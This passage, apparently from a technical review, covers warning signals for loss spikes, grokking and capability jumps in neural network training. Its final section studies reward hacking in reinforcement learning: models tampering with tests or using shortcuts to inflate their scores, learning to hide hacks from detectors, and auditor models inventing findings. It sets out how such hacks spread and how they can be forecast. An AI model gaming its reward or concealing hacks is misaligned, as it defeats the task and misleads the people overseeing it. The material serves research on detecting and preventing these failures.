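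Planned changes can have the same effect. In *COPUS* (2026), the learning rate went up whenever the batch size did, but Adam's average still reflected the old gradients, so the updates were briefly too large and the loss spiked. Every spike in those runs ended within a few steps without intervention.

Loss spikes were common in the training of the 375-billion-weight model. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. The first phase of the run that produced the final model contains 83 spikes, and half of them lasted four steps or fewer. In one typical spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. In a much worse episode, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still high when that stretch of training ended and the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy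 of the model.

Another 184 first-phase spikes occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded. Nobody knows how many of those would have ended by themselves, because returning to an earlier checkpoint prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A study based only on the finished run would miss 69% of the spikes in that phase, including some of the worst.

In practice, developers usually judge a spike by its width, meaning how long it lasts. For an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025) reports going back to a checkpoint only after wide spikes that the developers judged malignant. For the newer model, an automatic monitor went back to a checkpoint when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Such rules limit the damage, but they detect a spike only after it has happened, and developers have to reset the thresholds whenever the normal loss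 changes.

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a run diverges if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. The researchers mixed random tokens into the training data and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, which change the starting weights. In one example, they trained the same model on data with 15% noise four times, changing only the seed. Two runs diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one stayed stable. The settings therefore determine a probability of divergence, and a single run gives little information about that probability.

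They also ran the negative controls that many early-warning studies lack. With the same settings, none of the 20 clean-data runs at each model size diverged. With noisy data, the risk of divergence grew with the amount of noise and especially with the number of layers. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its data was noise.

The cause of a spike can distinguish a passing spike from a runaway better than the shape of the curve can. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then gets steadily worse. The problem starts in the final layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adam lets the average of these scores drift. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change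 the model's predictions. But computers often store the scores in a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Numbers in that format are 0.008 apart near 1 but 2 apart near 300, so rounding large scores erases the small differences that the predictions depend on.

In Chen and colleagues' small models, the scores grew in every run that used Adam on the final layer, including one with 32-bit numbers that stayed stable. An alarm based on large scores would have been false in that run. The rounding error was a more specific warning sign and grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Chen and colleagues also tested the cause directly by changing the precision. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and higher precision in the final layer prevented it over the periods they studied.

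Some escalations may stop because they weaken their own cause. At the edge of stability, larger swings flatten the loss surface around the network's current weights, which makes further growth less likely. Nothing comparable limits the drift in the final layer, and the damage from rounding grows as the drift continues. This comparison covers only two mechanisms, though, and Farid lists the cause of spikes in very large runs as an open problem.

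### How well warnings have worked

Gradient size is the most obvious indicator, but its record is mixed. In the 375-billion-weight run, the odds of a spike almost doubled for each standard deviation by which the gradient exceeded its usual size in the preceding ten steps. Large gradients 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable relation to spikes. The developers don't count the ten-step signal as an independent warning because it may be the start of the spike itself.

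*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced two known failures in small language models. In one, the gradient shrank from 0.08 to 0.01 as the problem developed, and in the other it stayed near 0.01 in both the stable and the failing run. The weight sizes were no easier to interpret, because 7.5 was normal in the first model while the second failed at about 2.5.

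Qiu and colleagues proposed a different signal, based on the direction in which each layer amplifies its inputs most. In a healthy layer, some inputs point along that direction and others against it. Before both failures, nearly all inputs came to point the same way. The shift was clear by step 6,671 in a run that failed around step 11,000, and by step 76 in one that failed around step 647. These lead times are long, but each comes from comparing one failing run with one stable run. Qiu and colleagues also chose which layers to examine after finding where the instability arose, and they give no false-alarm rate.

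*When Top-1 Fails* (2026) tested a collapse warning during the fine-tuning of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The warning went off in all 816 configurations, but none collapsed. A harmless feature of early training caused the false alarms. The largest gradient so far in training was a more useful indicator. From step 25 onwards, about three quarters of the configurations it flagged were unstable. It may work better for comparing configurations than for timing a spike within one run.

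Internal measurements can also reveal a risky configuration. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest attention score, a number that controls how strongly one token draws on another. With clean data and a high learning rate, some runs diverged in configurations where this score passed about 4,000 at step 1,000. With noisy data, the level was about 1,800. Some stable runs also exceeded these levels, so the score can't predict whether a particular run will diverge.

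The best measured result comes from Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*. They trained small transformers on a simple arithmetic task, set the alarm level on some runs and tested it on others. Their roughness measure is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss, divided by the standard deviation of that logarithm. Low roughness raised an alarm within the 500 steps before each of 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps.

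This rule is close to a test for critical slowing down. In a steady series with lag-1 autocorrelation a, the roughness is √(2(1 − a)), so low roughness means high autocorrelation. The one-weight example offers a possible explanation, since the loss's autocorrelation rises near the limit even when the weight's is negative. However, a smooth trend in the loss also lowers the roughness, and such trends caused the false alarms that Jäger and Füllsack found in growth curves.

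At the same rate, a run of 200,000 steps would produce about 49 false alarms. That might be tolerable in a run with dozens of real spikes, if the rule worked at that scale. But the rule predicts spikes, most of which may be harmless, and Karlov and Kravatskiy did not test whether it distinguishes between runs that recover after a spike and runs that diverge.

### Replays and deliberate disturbances

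Engineers can save the whole state of a training run and start again from it, which is impossible with a lake. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the 375-billion-weight model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. When the developers went back to step 196,000 instead, the run got past this point without spiking, and so did four later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500.

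The original checkpoint therefore already contained part of the problem, at least 38 steps before the spike. In the average case, the gradient showed no measurable change that early. Restarting from further back helped only temporarily. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the developers' system restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a restart from an earlier checkpoint got the run past them. Chen and colleagues likewise found that, in smaller models, skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only delayed later ones.

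Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) by disturbing a network on purpose. They copied it partway through training, shifted the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. They then blended the two finished networks. If the blend had a higher loss than either network, the two had ended in separate valleys of the loss.

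At the start of training, changing a single weight in one copy of an image classifier was enough to make the copies diverge. After 0.5% of training, the same disturbances had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large ones still separated the copies. The distance between copies did not grow exponentially, contrary to what a simple linear model would predict. Some language models, however, were more sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning if they had trained for longer beforehand.

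Both copies usually ended up performing about equally well, so these results concern which solution a network reaches, not whether its loss explodes. Kwok and colleagues measured the separation mainly at the end and did not time recovery. The 2024 work on orbital stability comes closer because it follows slightly shifted copies and estimates the average rate at which they move apart.

Engineers could test for critical slowing down directly by timing the recovery from a small shift. They would shift a copy of the model in the steepest direction and compare it with the original after each training step. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.01, ten steps would shrink the shift to 35% of its original size at a steepness of 190 and to 82% at 198, but at 202 the shift would grow to 122%. If the shift changed sign at each step, the weight would be overshooting. Both copies would train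 on the same batches, so much of the noise would cancel and the test would not need a long record.

A small shift measures the gain only near the current path. At a steepness of 202, it would show growth even if larger swings would later flatten the curve and stop the growth. To study larger swings, the engineer could start many copies from the beginning of a real spike, give each a different order of batches, and count how many recover. Running twenty copies for 600 steps each, the period in Zhang and colleagues' definition of divergence, would take 12,000 steps, or about 2.7% of the 450,000 in the large model's run.

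## Experiments on sudden capability gains in training

A network can also improve abruptly during training, performing at chance on a task for thousands of steps and then mastering it within a few hundred. Researchers can produce these jumps in small networks and repeat them with different random seeds. They can also build comparison networks in which the jump cannot happen, which lets them count an indicator's false alarms.

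### Grokking and induction heads

In grokking, a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The usual example is addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained small transformers on 30% of all such sums. They had memorised these after about 250 steps, but needed about 8,900 steps on average to get most of the other sums right. Grokking depended on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Without it, three networks still had not grokked after 50,000 steps.

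Induction heads are circuits that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head predicts "Lovelace". To make this possible, a previous-token head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head in a later layer finds a token that followed "Ada" and copies it. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), earlier studies found that these heads form after the model has learned which tokens tend to follow which.

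Both jumps normally end on a new plateau, because a network that already answers every question correctly cannot improve its accuracy any further. Yang's theory describes the formation of new structure in a network with the equation

ε' = aε − αε³,

where ε is the amount of new structure, a is the instability of the old state and α is a positive constant. While ε is small, the last term is negligible and growth is exponential. Growth stops at √(a/α). With a = 0.01, α = 1 and a starting value of 0.0001, ε takes about 460 time units to reach a tenth of its final size, but only about 300 more to reach nine tenths. An observer would see almost nothing for a long time and then a jump.

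Even a perfect forecast of grokking would not show that an indicator can tell a passing spike from a runaway. Forecasting grokking means predicting when the rise will start, since its end point is roughly known. Someone watching a spike has already seen the rise start and needs to predict where it will end.

Some jumps also come from the scoring rather than the network. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection in 2023, as Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Suppose a model must get ten tokens right in a row. As its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Measures that give partial credit avoid these misleading jumps.

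### A forecast for each run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most thorough test of such forecasts. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe measured how much better each model predicted repeated sequences, and dated its jump to the point where this advantage reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. An advantage of 2 nats means giving the correct token about seven times the probability. The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

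Howe then compared signals that might predict the order and timing of the jumps. A rank correlation of 1 means a signal puts the runs in exactly the right order.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Gradual early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not given |

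Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight so that the rule would perform as well as possible. The rule ranked the runs as well as the previous-token head did, but it mostly detected jumps that had already begun, and in the worst case it was 25 steps late.

To forecast the jump from the alarm, Howe used 15 runs to calibrate a 300-step interval centred 975 steps after the previous-token head formed. The jump fell within this interval in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, in new settings. It was right in all 10 runs of a wider model trained on fewer repeated passages, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

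A much simpler forecast would also have done fairly well. All 30 jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so before training starts on any similar run, someone who had seen these runs could guess step 6,525. For the original 30, that guess is off by at most 875 steps. Using the previous-token head reduces the error to about 150 steps, but that forecast isn't available until training is about 85% of the way to the jump.

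### Runs in which the jump cannot happen

Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None of them set off an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten models trained without repetition, but in this language it was useful only for copying, so the controls were an easy test for false alarms.

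Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction. The previous-token head still formed in ten models that could not learn to copy, and all ten produced false alarms between steps 650 and 4,400.

The fix was to require both a previous-token head and the first signs of copying in the same test. This combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs on the trap language where copying was possible, it went off before every jump, with a median lead of 1,900 steps, and put the runs in the right order. Copying behaviour alone was not reliable either, since it gave brief false alarms in two of those ten runs.

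Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when the alarm suits the language. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The controls were also easy cases, because the models could not learn to copy. A model that begins to learn and then stalls would be a harder test, and more like a spike that stops by itself.

### When the training recipe changes

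The lead of 975 steps varied with the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a steadier pattern, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the jump. A new rule based on this pattern predicted that the jump would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

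This rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts a jump between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original one and nearly as wide as the whole range of jump times in the first 30 runs.

Howe had seen a similar trade-off in 466 earlier grokking runs, which used modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. Interventions in some of these runs changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100, and several also broke the usual link between grokking and the overall size of the weights.

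On familiar types of runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe trained it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, the warning time fell sharply. The forecaster had relied on the size of the weights to suppress false alarms, and the interventions had changed the size of the weights.

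A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones. Howe got better results by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier work had shown grokking was possible. The combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning after the recipe changed. Alarm levels fitted to arithmetic did not work for images, or vice versa.

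Two other results show how much depends on the controls. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, because the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their jumps. Howe also tried a spectral indicator that needed no labelled answers. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in the first validation but raised false alarms on fresh controls. It had been detecting mainly Howe's interventions, not the approach of grokking.

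Evidence from larger models is limited to the order of events. Howe examined public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, which are families of open language models. In all three, the previous-token head formed before copying. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, for example, had the head but no advantage on repeated text. All five Pythia series that Howe examined made the jump after about 2.1 billion tokens, and each setting had only one run, so these models cannot be used to test whether the method forecasts differences between runs.

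The method also requires researchers to know which circuit comes first, as they do for induction heads. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models usually have a single run and no blocked versions to compare it with. Howe worked alone and used models small enough to train on one graphics card. The forecasting rules were recorded before each test, but in a public repository rather than with an independent registry. Replication by another group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

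### Geometric and spectral indicators

Other researchers have looked for warnings that do not require knowing the circuit. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of training batches matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu trained a network on batch A and then B, and separately on B and then A. The indicator is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the step sizes. On a loss surface without curvature, the distance is zero. The alarm goes off when the indicator exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

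Xu tested the indicator on two tasks, turning commands into sequences of actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. The warning came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs on the first task and at least 14 of 15 on the second, sometimes by tens of thousands of steps. Training changes that suppressed part of the curvature effect delayed or prevented grokking, which suggests that the indicator is related to the cause of grokking.

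The alarm is much less useful for predicting when grokking will happen. In three bracket runs at the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200, but grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two command runs, the alarm came at step 1,500 and grokking at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Xu reports a close mathematical relation between lead time and grokking time, but this partly follows from the definition of lead time. Lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so it nearly equals the grokking time when the alarm comes very early.

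The false-alarm rate is also unclear. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but supports this only by noting that none of the six grokked. Some could still have raised an alarm. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, well above the tenfold rise in the alarm rule, though those runs may have stayed below the rule's fixed minimum.

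Yang's indicator compares two ways of describing a network's internal representations, as a single cloud or as several clusters. It crosses its threshold when the single cloud stops being a stable description. This happened within about 60 steps in every run, including the three runs without weight decay that never grokked. Yang interprets the crossing as the point when a network becomes able to grok, and uses weight decay to predict the wait until it does. The wait was about 8,900 steps with strong weight decay and about 147,000 with a tenth as much. Because the engineer chooses the weight decay before training, the indicator contributed little to these forecasts.

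Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, give the clearest count of false alarms. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to the correct answers on 100 examples and fitted a linear model to the recent changes. An alarm goes off when the fit's error rises far above its usual level in that run. They tested three alarm rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

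| Indicator | Grokking runs with an earlier alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Order of batches | At least 25 of 27 | No clear count |
| Clusters | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Linear fit, error 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Linear fit, 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Linear fit, 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The middle rule, which Wang and colleagues had chosen beforehand, gave a median lead of 1,068 steps. On another set of seeds, it missed every run that grokked.

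Wang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with how their alarms performed. An alarm that detects only 40% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 25% can have an AUC of at most 0.85 (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1). The reported AUC is probably higher because it was calculated from whole runs, including the jump itself, whereas a useful alarm has to come before the jump. When they used the alarm to trigger a cut in the learning rate, the networks did not reliably grok sooner, and one run in ten failed.

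Other work does not provide a usable error rate. Howe describes spectral indicators by Hennick and Corlouer (2026) that showed precursors in four kinds of transition, but notes that the pair report neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses the geometry of gradients to locate the transition. Its procedure allows for negative controls, but aligns the measurements with the moment of grokking, which nobody knows in advance.

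*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) estimates the time left before grokking from spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variation is spread over different directions. The formula makes the remaining time proportional to the entropy's distance from a threshold, raised to the power 1.65, and explains about half of the variance in remaining time across ten runs. All the data behind the formula come from runs that grokked, so the fit cannot show how often the entropy approaches the threshold without a jump.

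The paper compares this pattern to critical slowing down, but the two are only loosely similar. Under the formula, halving the distance to the threshold cuts the remaining time to about 32% of its previous value, so the entropy moves faster as it nears the threshold. The formula also doesn't measure recovery from disturbances.

### Slowing down in language-model training

Critical slowing down may still explain why some networks take so long to generalise. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) studies a simple classifier in which the overfitting solution and the generalising solution exchange stability at a critical value of one setting. Near that value, the loss surface is almost flat in some directions, so training can stay near the wrong solution for a very long time. But the experimenter fixes this setting before training, so slow progress indicates that the setting is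 near its critical value, not that the network is approaching a threshold as it trains.

A slowing loss curve is even weaker evidence, because an alarm based on it would go off in ordinary runs. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) describes a fast fall in loss followed by a slow one as the standard pattern of language-model training.

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) found critical slowing down in the text that language models generate. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Near a temperature of 1, the mix of word types took longer to settle as the text went on than at higher or lower temperatures. In partly trained Pythia models, the slowing appeared after about 100 training steps. This slowing happens from word to word within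 a text, so it does not show that training slows before a jump in capability. Nakaishi and colleagues did not test the slowing as an early warning or measure false alarms.

Other studies describe abrupt changes during training without testing an early-warning indicator. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks how representations of text change from layer to layer in one Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. Between steps 256 and 512, most representations in the deeper layers moved into the region typical of trained models. Differences between their paths through the layers then began to shrink, which fits a move to a new stable state. However, the representations also lay in that region at step 0, so an alarm based on their position alone would have gone off before any training. Song and colleagues examined 19 checkpoints from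 this one run and reported no false-alarm rate.

Hong and Hong trained a much smaller, character-level model on Shakespeare. The variety of misspelled words peaked around step 250 and then collapsed, while correct words became longer. The temporary increase in errors coincided with the transition, so it gave no advance warning. All five runs showed the same change, so there were no runs without a transition in which to check for false alarms.

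Rising variance can also come too late. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) tracks a language model's accuracy on individual problems as it learns to reason. Accuracy on each problem jumps, and its variance peaks during the jump, which the paper interprets as a sign of a phase transition. But if each answer is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The variance is 0.02 when p is 2%, reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50%, and falls back to 0.02 when p is 98%. Any rise in p from near 0% to near 100%, gradual or sudden, produces this peak, and at the peak the model is already solving the problem half the time.

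## Experiments on reward hacking and collapse in reinforcement learning

Grokking ends on a predictable plateau. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, is harder to judge. Developers don't want any increase in the rate of hacking, and the rate may level off only when nearly every attempt is a hack.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to the gap between what developers want and what they can score. For example, a developer who wants correct programs may reward programs that pass a set of tests. Early in training, passing more tests usually means writing better code. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that pass more tests without being better code, such as code that tampers with the tests.

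### How a hack spreads

A model tries a hack now and then, the scorer rewards it, and training makes it more likely in the next batch, where it earns more reward. Suppose the model hacks in a share p of its attempts and works honestly in the rest, and hacking scores Δ more on average. The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory then gives

p' = ηΔp(1 − p),

where η is the learning rate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* derives this equation as the limit of standard learning rules when the steps become very small (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums it up as growing whatever is above average).

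While hacking is rare, each step multiplies its share of attempts by about e^(ηΔ), the loop gain. With ηΔ = 0.02, the gain is 1.02, and hacking takes about 230 steps to grow from 1% to 50% and another 230 to reach 99%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such growth "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

The training method affects how much the starting share matters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses plain gradient ascent, which reinforces rare behaviours more weakly. With two behaviours, a rare behaviour's share p at first grows at a rate proportional to p². It takes about nine times as long to reach 50% from 0.1% as from 1%, compared with 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for individual attempts, with added noise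 from each batch. The equation also includes the influence of attempts on one another, since reinforcing one attempt can make similar attempts more likely on other tasks.

A behaviour can also spread without being rewarded itself. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a trait's average into the covariance between the trait and reproductive success (or, in training, reinforcement) and any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. If boastful answers happen to be correct more often, the covariance is positive and boasting spreads, even though boasting itself isn't scored.

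*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on features inside a model learning to solve school maths problems. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which removed the equation's second term. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately described how the features changed. Some features rose but levelled off early, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

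The same reasoning applies to reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out rarer. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader later in training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Developers therefore have to measure whether the loop is operating in a given run rather than infer it from theory.

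### What can stop the rise

In the replicator equation, a hack stops spreading when no honest attempts remain to be replaced or when its advantage Δ disappears. When the score saturates, the spread stops for the first reason, since nearly all attempts now score alike. The rise limits itself, but almost every attempt still contains the hack.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the rise earlier. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the usual version, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. With two behaviours, hacking settles where

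final odds = starting odds × e^(Δ/β).

The table applies this formula to a hack that starts at 1% and has an advantage of 1.

| Penalty weight β | Final share of hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The initial growth rate is ηΔ in all three cases, because the penalty is zero until the model has moved. An observer who saw only the first steps could not tell whether a hack would stop at 7% or take over.

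Variance and autocorrelation would not help either. In this model, the log odds approach their final value at a constant rate, ηβ, so there is no loss of stability to detect. The standard indicators fit better if Δ slowly rises from negative to positive, for example because the model is getting better at a hack it used to botch. The hack's share of attempts would then take longer and longer to fall back after a chance increase. But the measurements would be poor. If hacking makes up 0.1% of attempts, about 78% of batches of 250 attempts contain no hacks.

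Developers can also correct the reward so that Δ becomes negative. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Two rewards that scored each investigation separately led the auditor to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were more robust, and including models without hidden bad behaviour kept false accusations rare. Because these improvements came from deliberate changes to the training, they don't show that hacking stops by itself.

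A correction can also make hacking harder to see. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn that adding a hack detector to the reward may teach a model to hide its hacks. The measured share would then fall while the real share stayed high.

Lowering the learning rate does not remove the hack's advantage. Halving it only doubles the time the hack takes to spread.

### Defining when hacking begins

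To measure lead time, researchers need to know when the predicted event happened. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this possible by planting known flaws in a scorer. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to follow instructions and answer health questions. A larger language model scored the answers against a written list of criteria to produce the clean reward. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen shortcut. The shortcuts were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The model was trained to maximise the total, called the proxy reward.

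The researchers tracked the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut, both smoothed over time. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both quantities reached their thresholds. The step found most often became the reference onset, and the earliest and latest steps formed an interval around it.

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs with hacking, changing the threshold that defines onset moved it by at most 46 steps. In the sixth, where the shortcut was a format, onset was at step 301 by the reference definition and step 443 by the strictest. An alarm at step 350 would be 49 steps late by the reference definition but 93 steps early by the strictest, so the choice of threshold can determine whether an alarm counts as a warning.

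The format shortcut probably spread slowly because it was hard for the model to produce. When Wang, Hao and colleagues directly prompted the model to use each shortcut, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

The gap between the proxy and clean rewards is 0.5 times the share of answers that received the bonus, so both the gap and the share measure how common the shortcut is. An onset does not require the clean reward to fall, but the clean reward did level off or fall after onset while the proxy kept rising. On a test of instruction-following, the three hacking models scored 24% to 27%, compared with 33% for a model trained without a planted flaw.

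Wang, Hao and colleagues also found a possible early indicator in the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. They measured whether answers with the shortcut were more or less likely to succeed at the real task. Hacking began at steps 68 and 116 where the shortcut was associated with success, and at steps 460 and 478 where it was clearly associated with failure. This fits the Price equation, because a shortcut that accompanies good answers spreads along with them. Still, six runs are too few to establish how well the indicator predicts onset.

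### Forecasting hacking before a run starts

Deng and colleagues define onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. They collected 325 runs under 33 training recipes, with more than 19.3 million attempts at programming problems. The models had 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights, and each environment contained one of two loopholes.

A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The replicator equation shows how a lower growth rate, ηΔ, can outweigh a higher starting rate. A model that starts out hacking 1% of the time with ηΔ = 0.02 reaches 50% after about 230 steps, while one that starts at 10% with ηΔ = 0.005 needs about 440.

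Chance also affects when hacking begins, because training cannot reinforce a hack until the model tries it. If the model hacks in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts at the same problem has a 15% chance of including at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. This may be why hacking began earlier when Deng and colleagues allowed more attempts per problem. Chance also helps explain why runs with identical recipes reached onset at different times.

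The simulator SimHack tracks the probability that an attempt at each problem produces a correct solution, a hack or some other result. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities. The update strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and adds new ones, and results on one problem can affect others. SimHack learns the update rule from a few real training runs and can then simulate a new training recipe many times without training a model with it.

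Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and tested it on eight new recipes for the larger model, with ten real runs per recipe. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early end of the onset range | 7.9% | 8.3% |

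A simulator can be more accurate than real runs because five runs give a noisy estimate of a median, while SimHack produces 100 simulated runs per recipe. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears in the last row, the most important one for a developer who wants to know how long training is likely to stay safe. For an onset at step 200, an error of 11.3% is about 23 steps.

SimHack's forecasts helped choose training recipes. SimHack found that reordering the same problems could delay the onset of hacking by 96.6%, and real training runs confirmed the delay. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

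SimHack forecasts when hacking will dominate, but only for loopholes that the developers already know and can detect. The evaluation also used the final step as the onset for runs that never reached 50%, so a low error does not show that the simulator can distinguish runs that will hack from runs that won't.

### Collapses that did not reverse

Some rises in reward end in collapse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also earned a bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The bonus could add or subtract at most 0.1 per attempt, so it looked harmless.

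The training method, GRPO, made the tiny bonus dangerous because it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all fail and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their adjusted scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses a tenth as large give the same adjusted scores. So when every attempt fails, the bonus alone determines the update, however small it is.

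All eleven runs that kept the bonus under this scaling collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less, and varying the size of the bonus tenfold made no difference. On the household tasks, the agents came to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The title compares them to someone who retreats to a dark room because nothing surprising happens there. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance matched that of training without a bonus.

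In the two larger models, the success rate improved before it collapsed. Removing the bonus while the rate was still improving was the only schedule change that prevented the collapse. The rise in prediction accuracy was self-limiting, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but none of the interventions Wang tried after the collapse restored the agents' performance. A likely reason is that when almost every attempt fails, a group of attempts rarely contains a success for training to reinforce.

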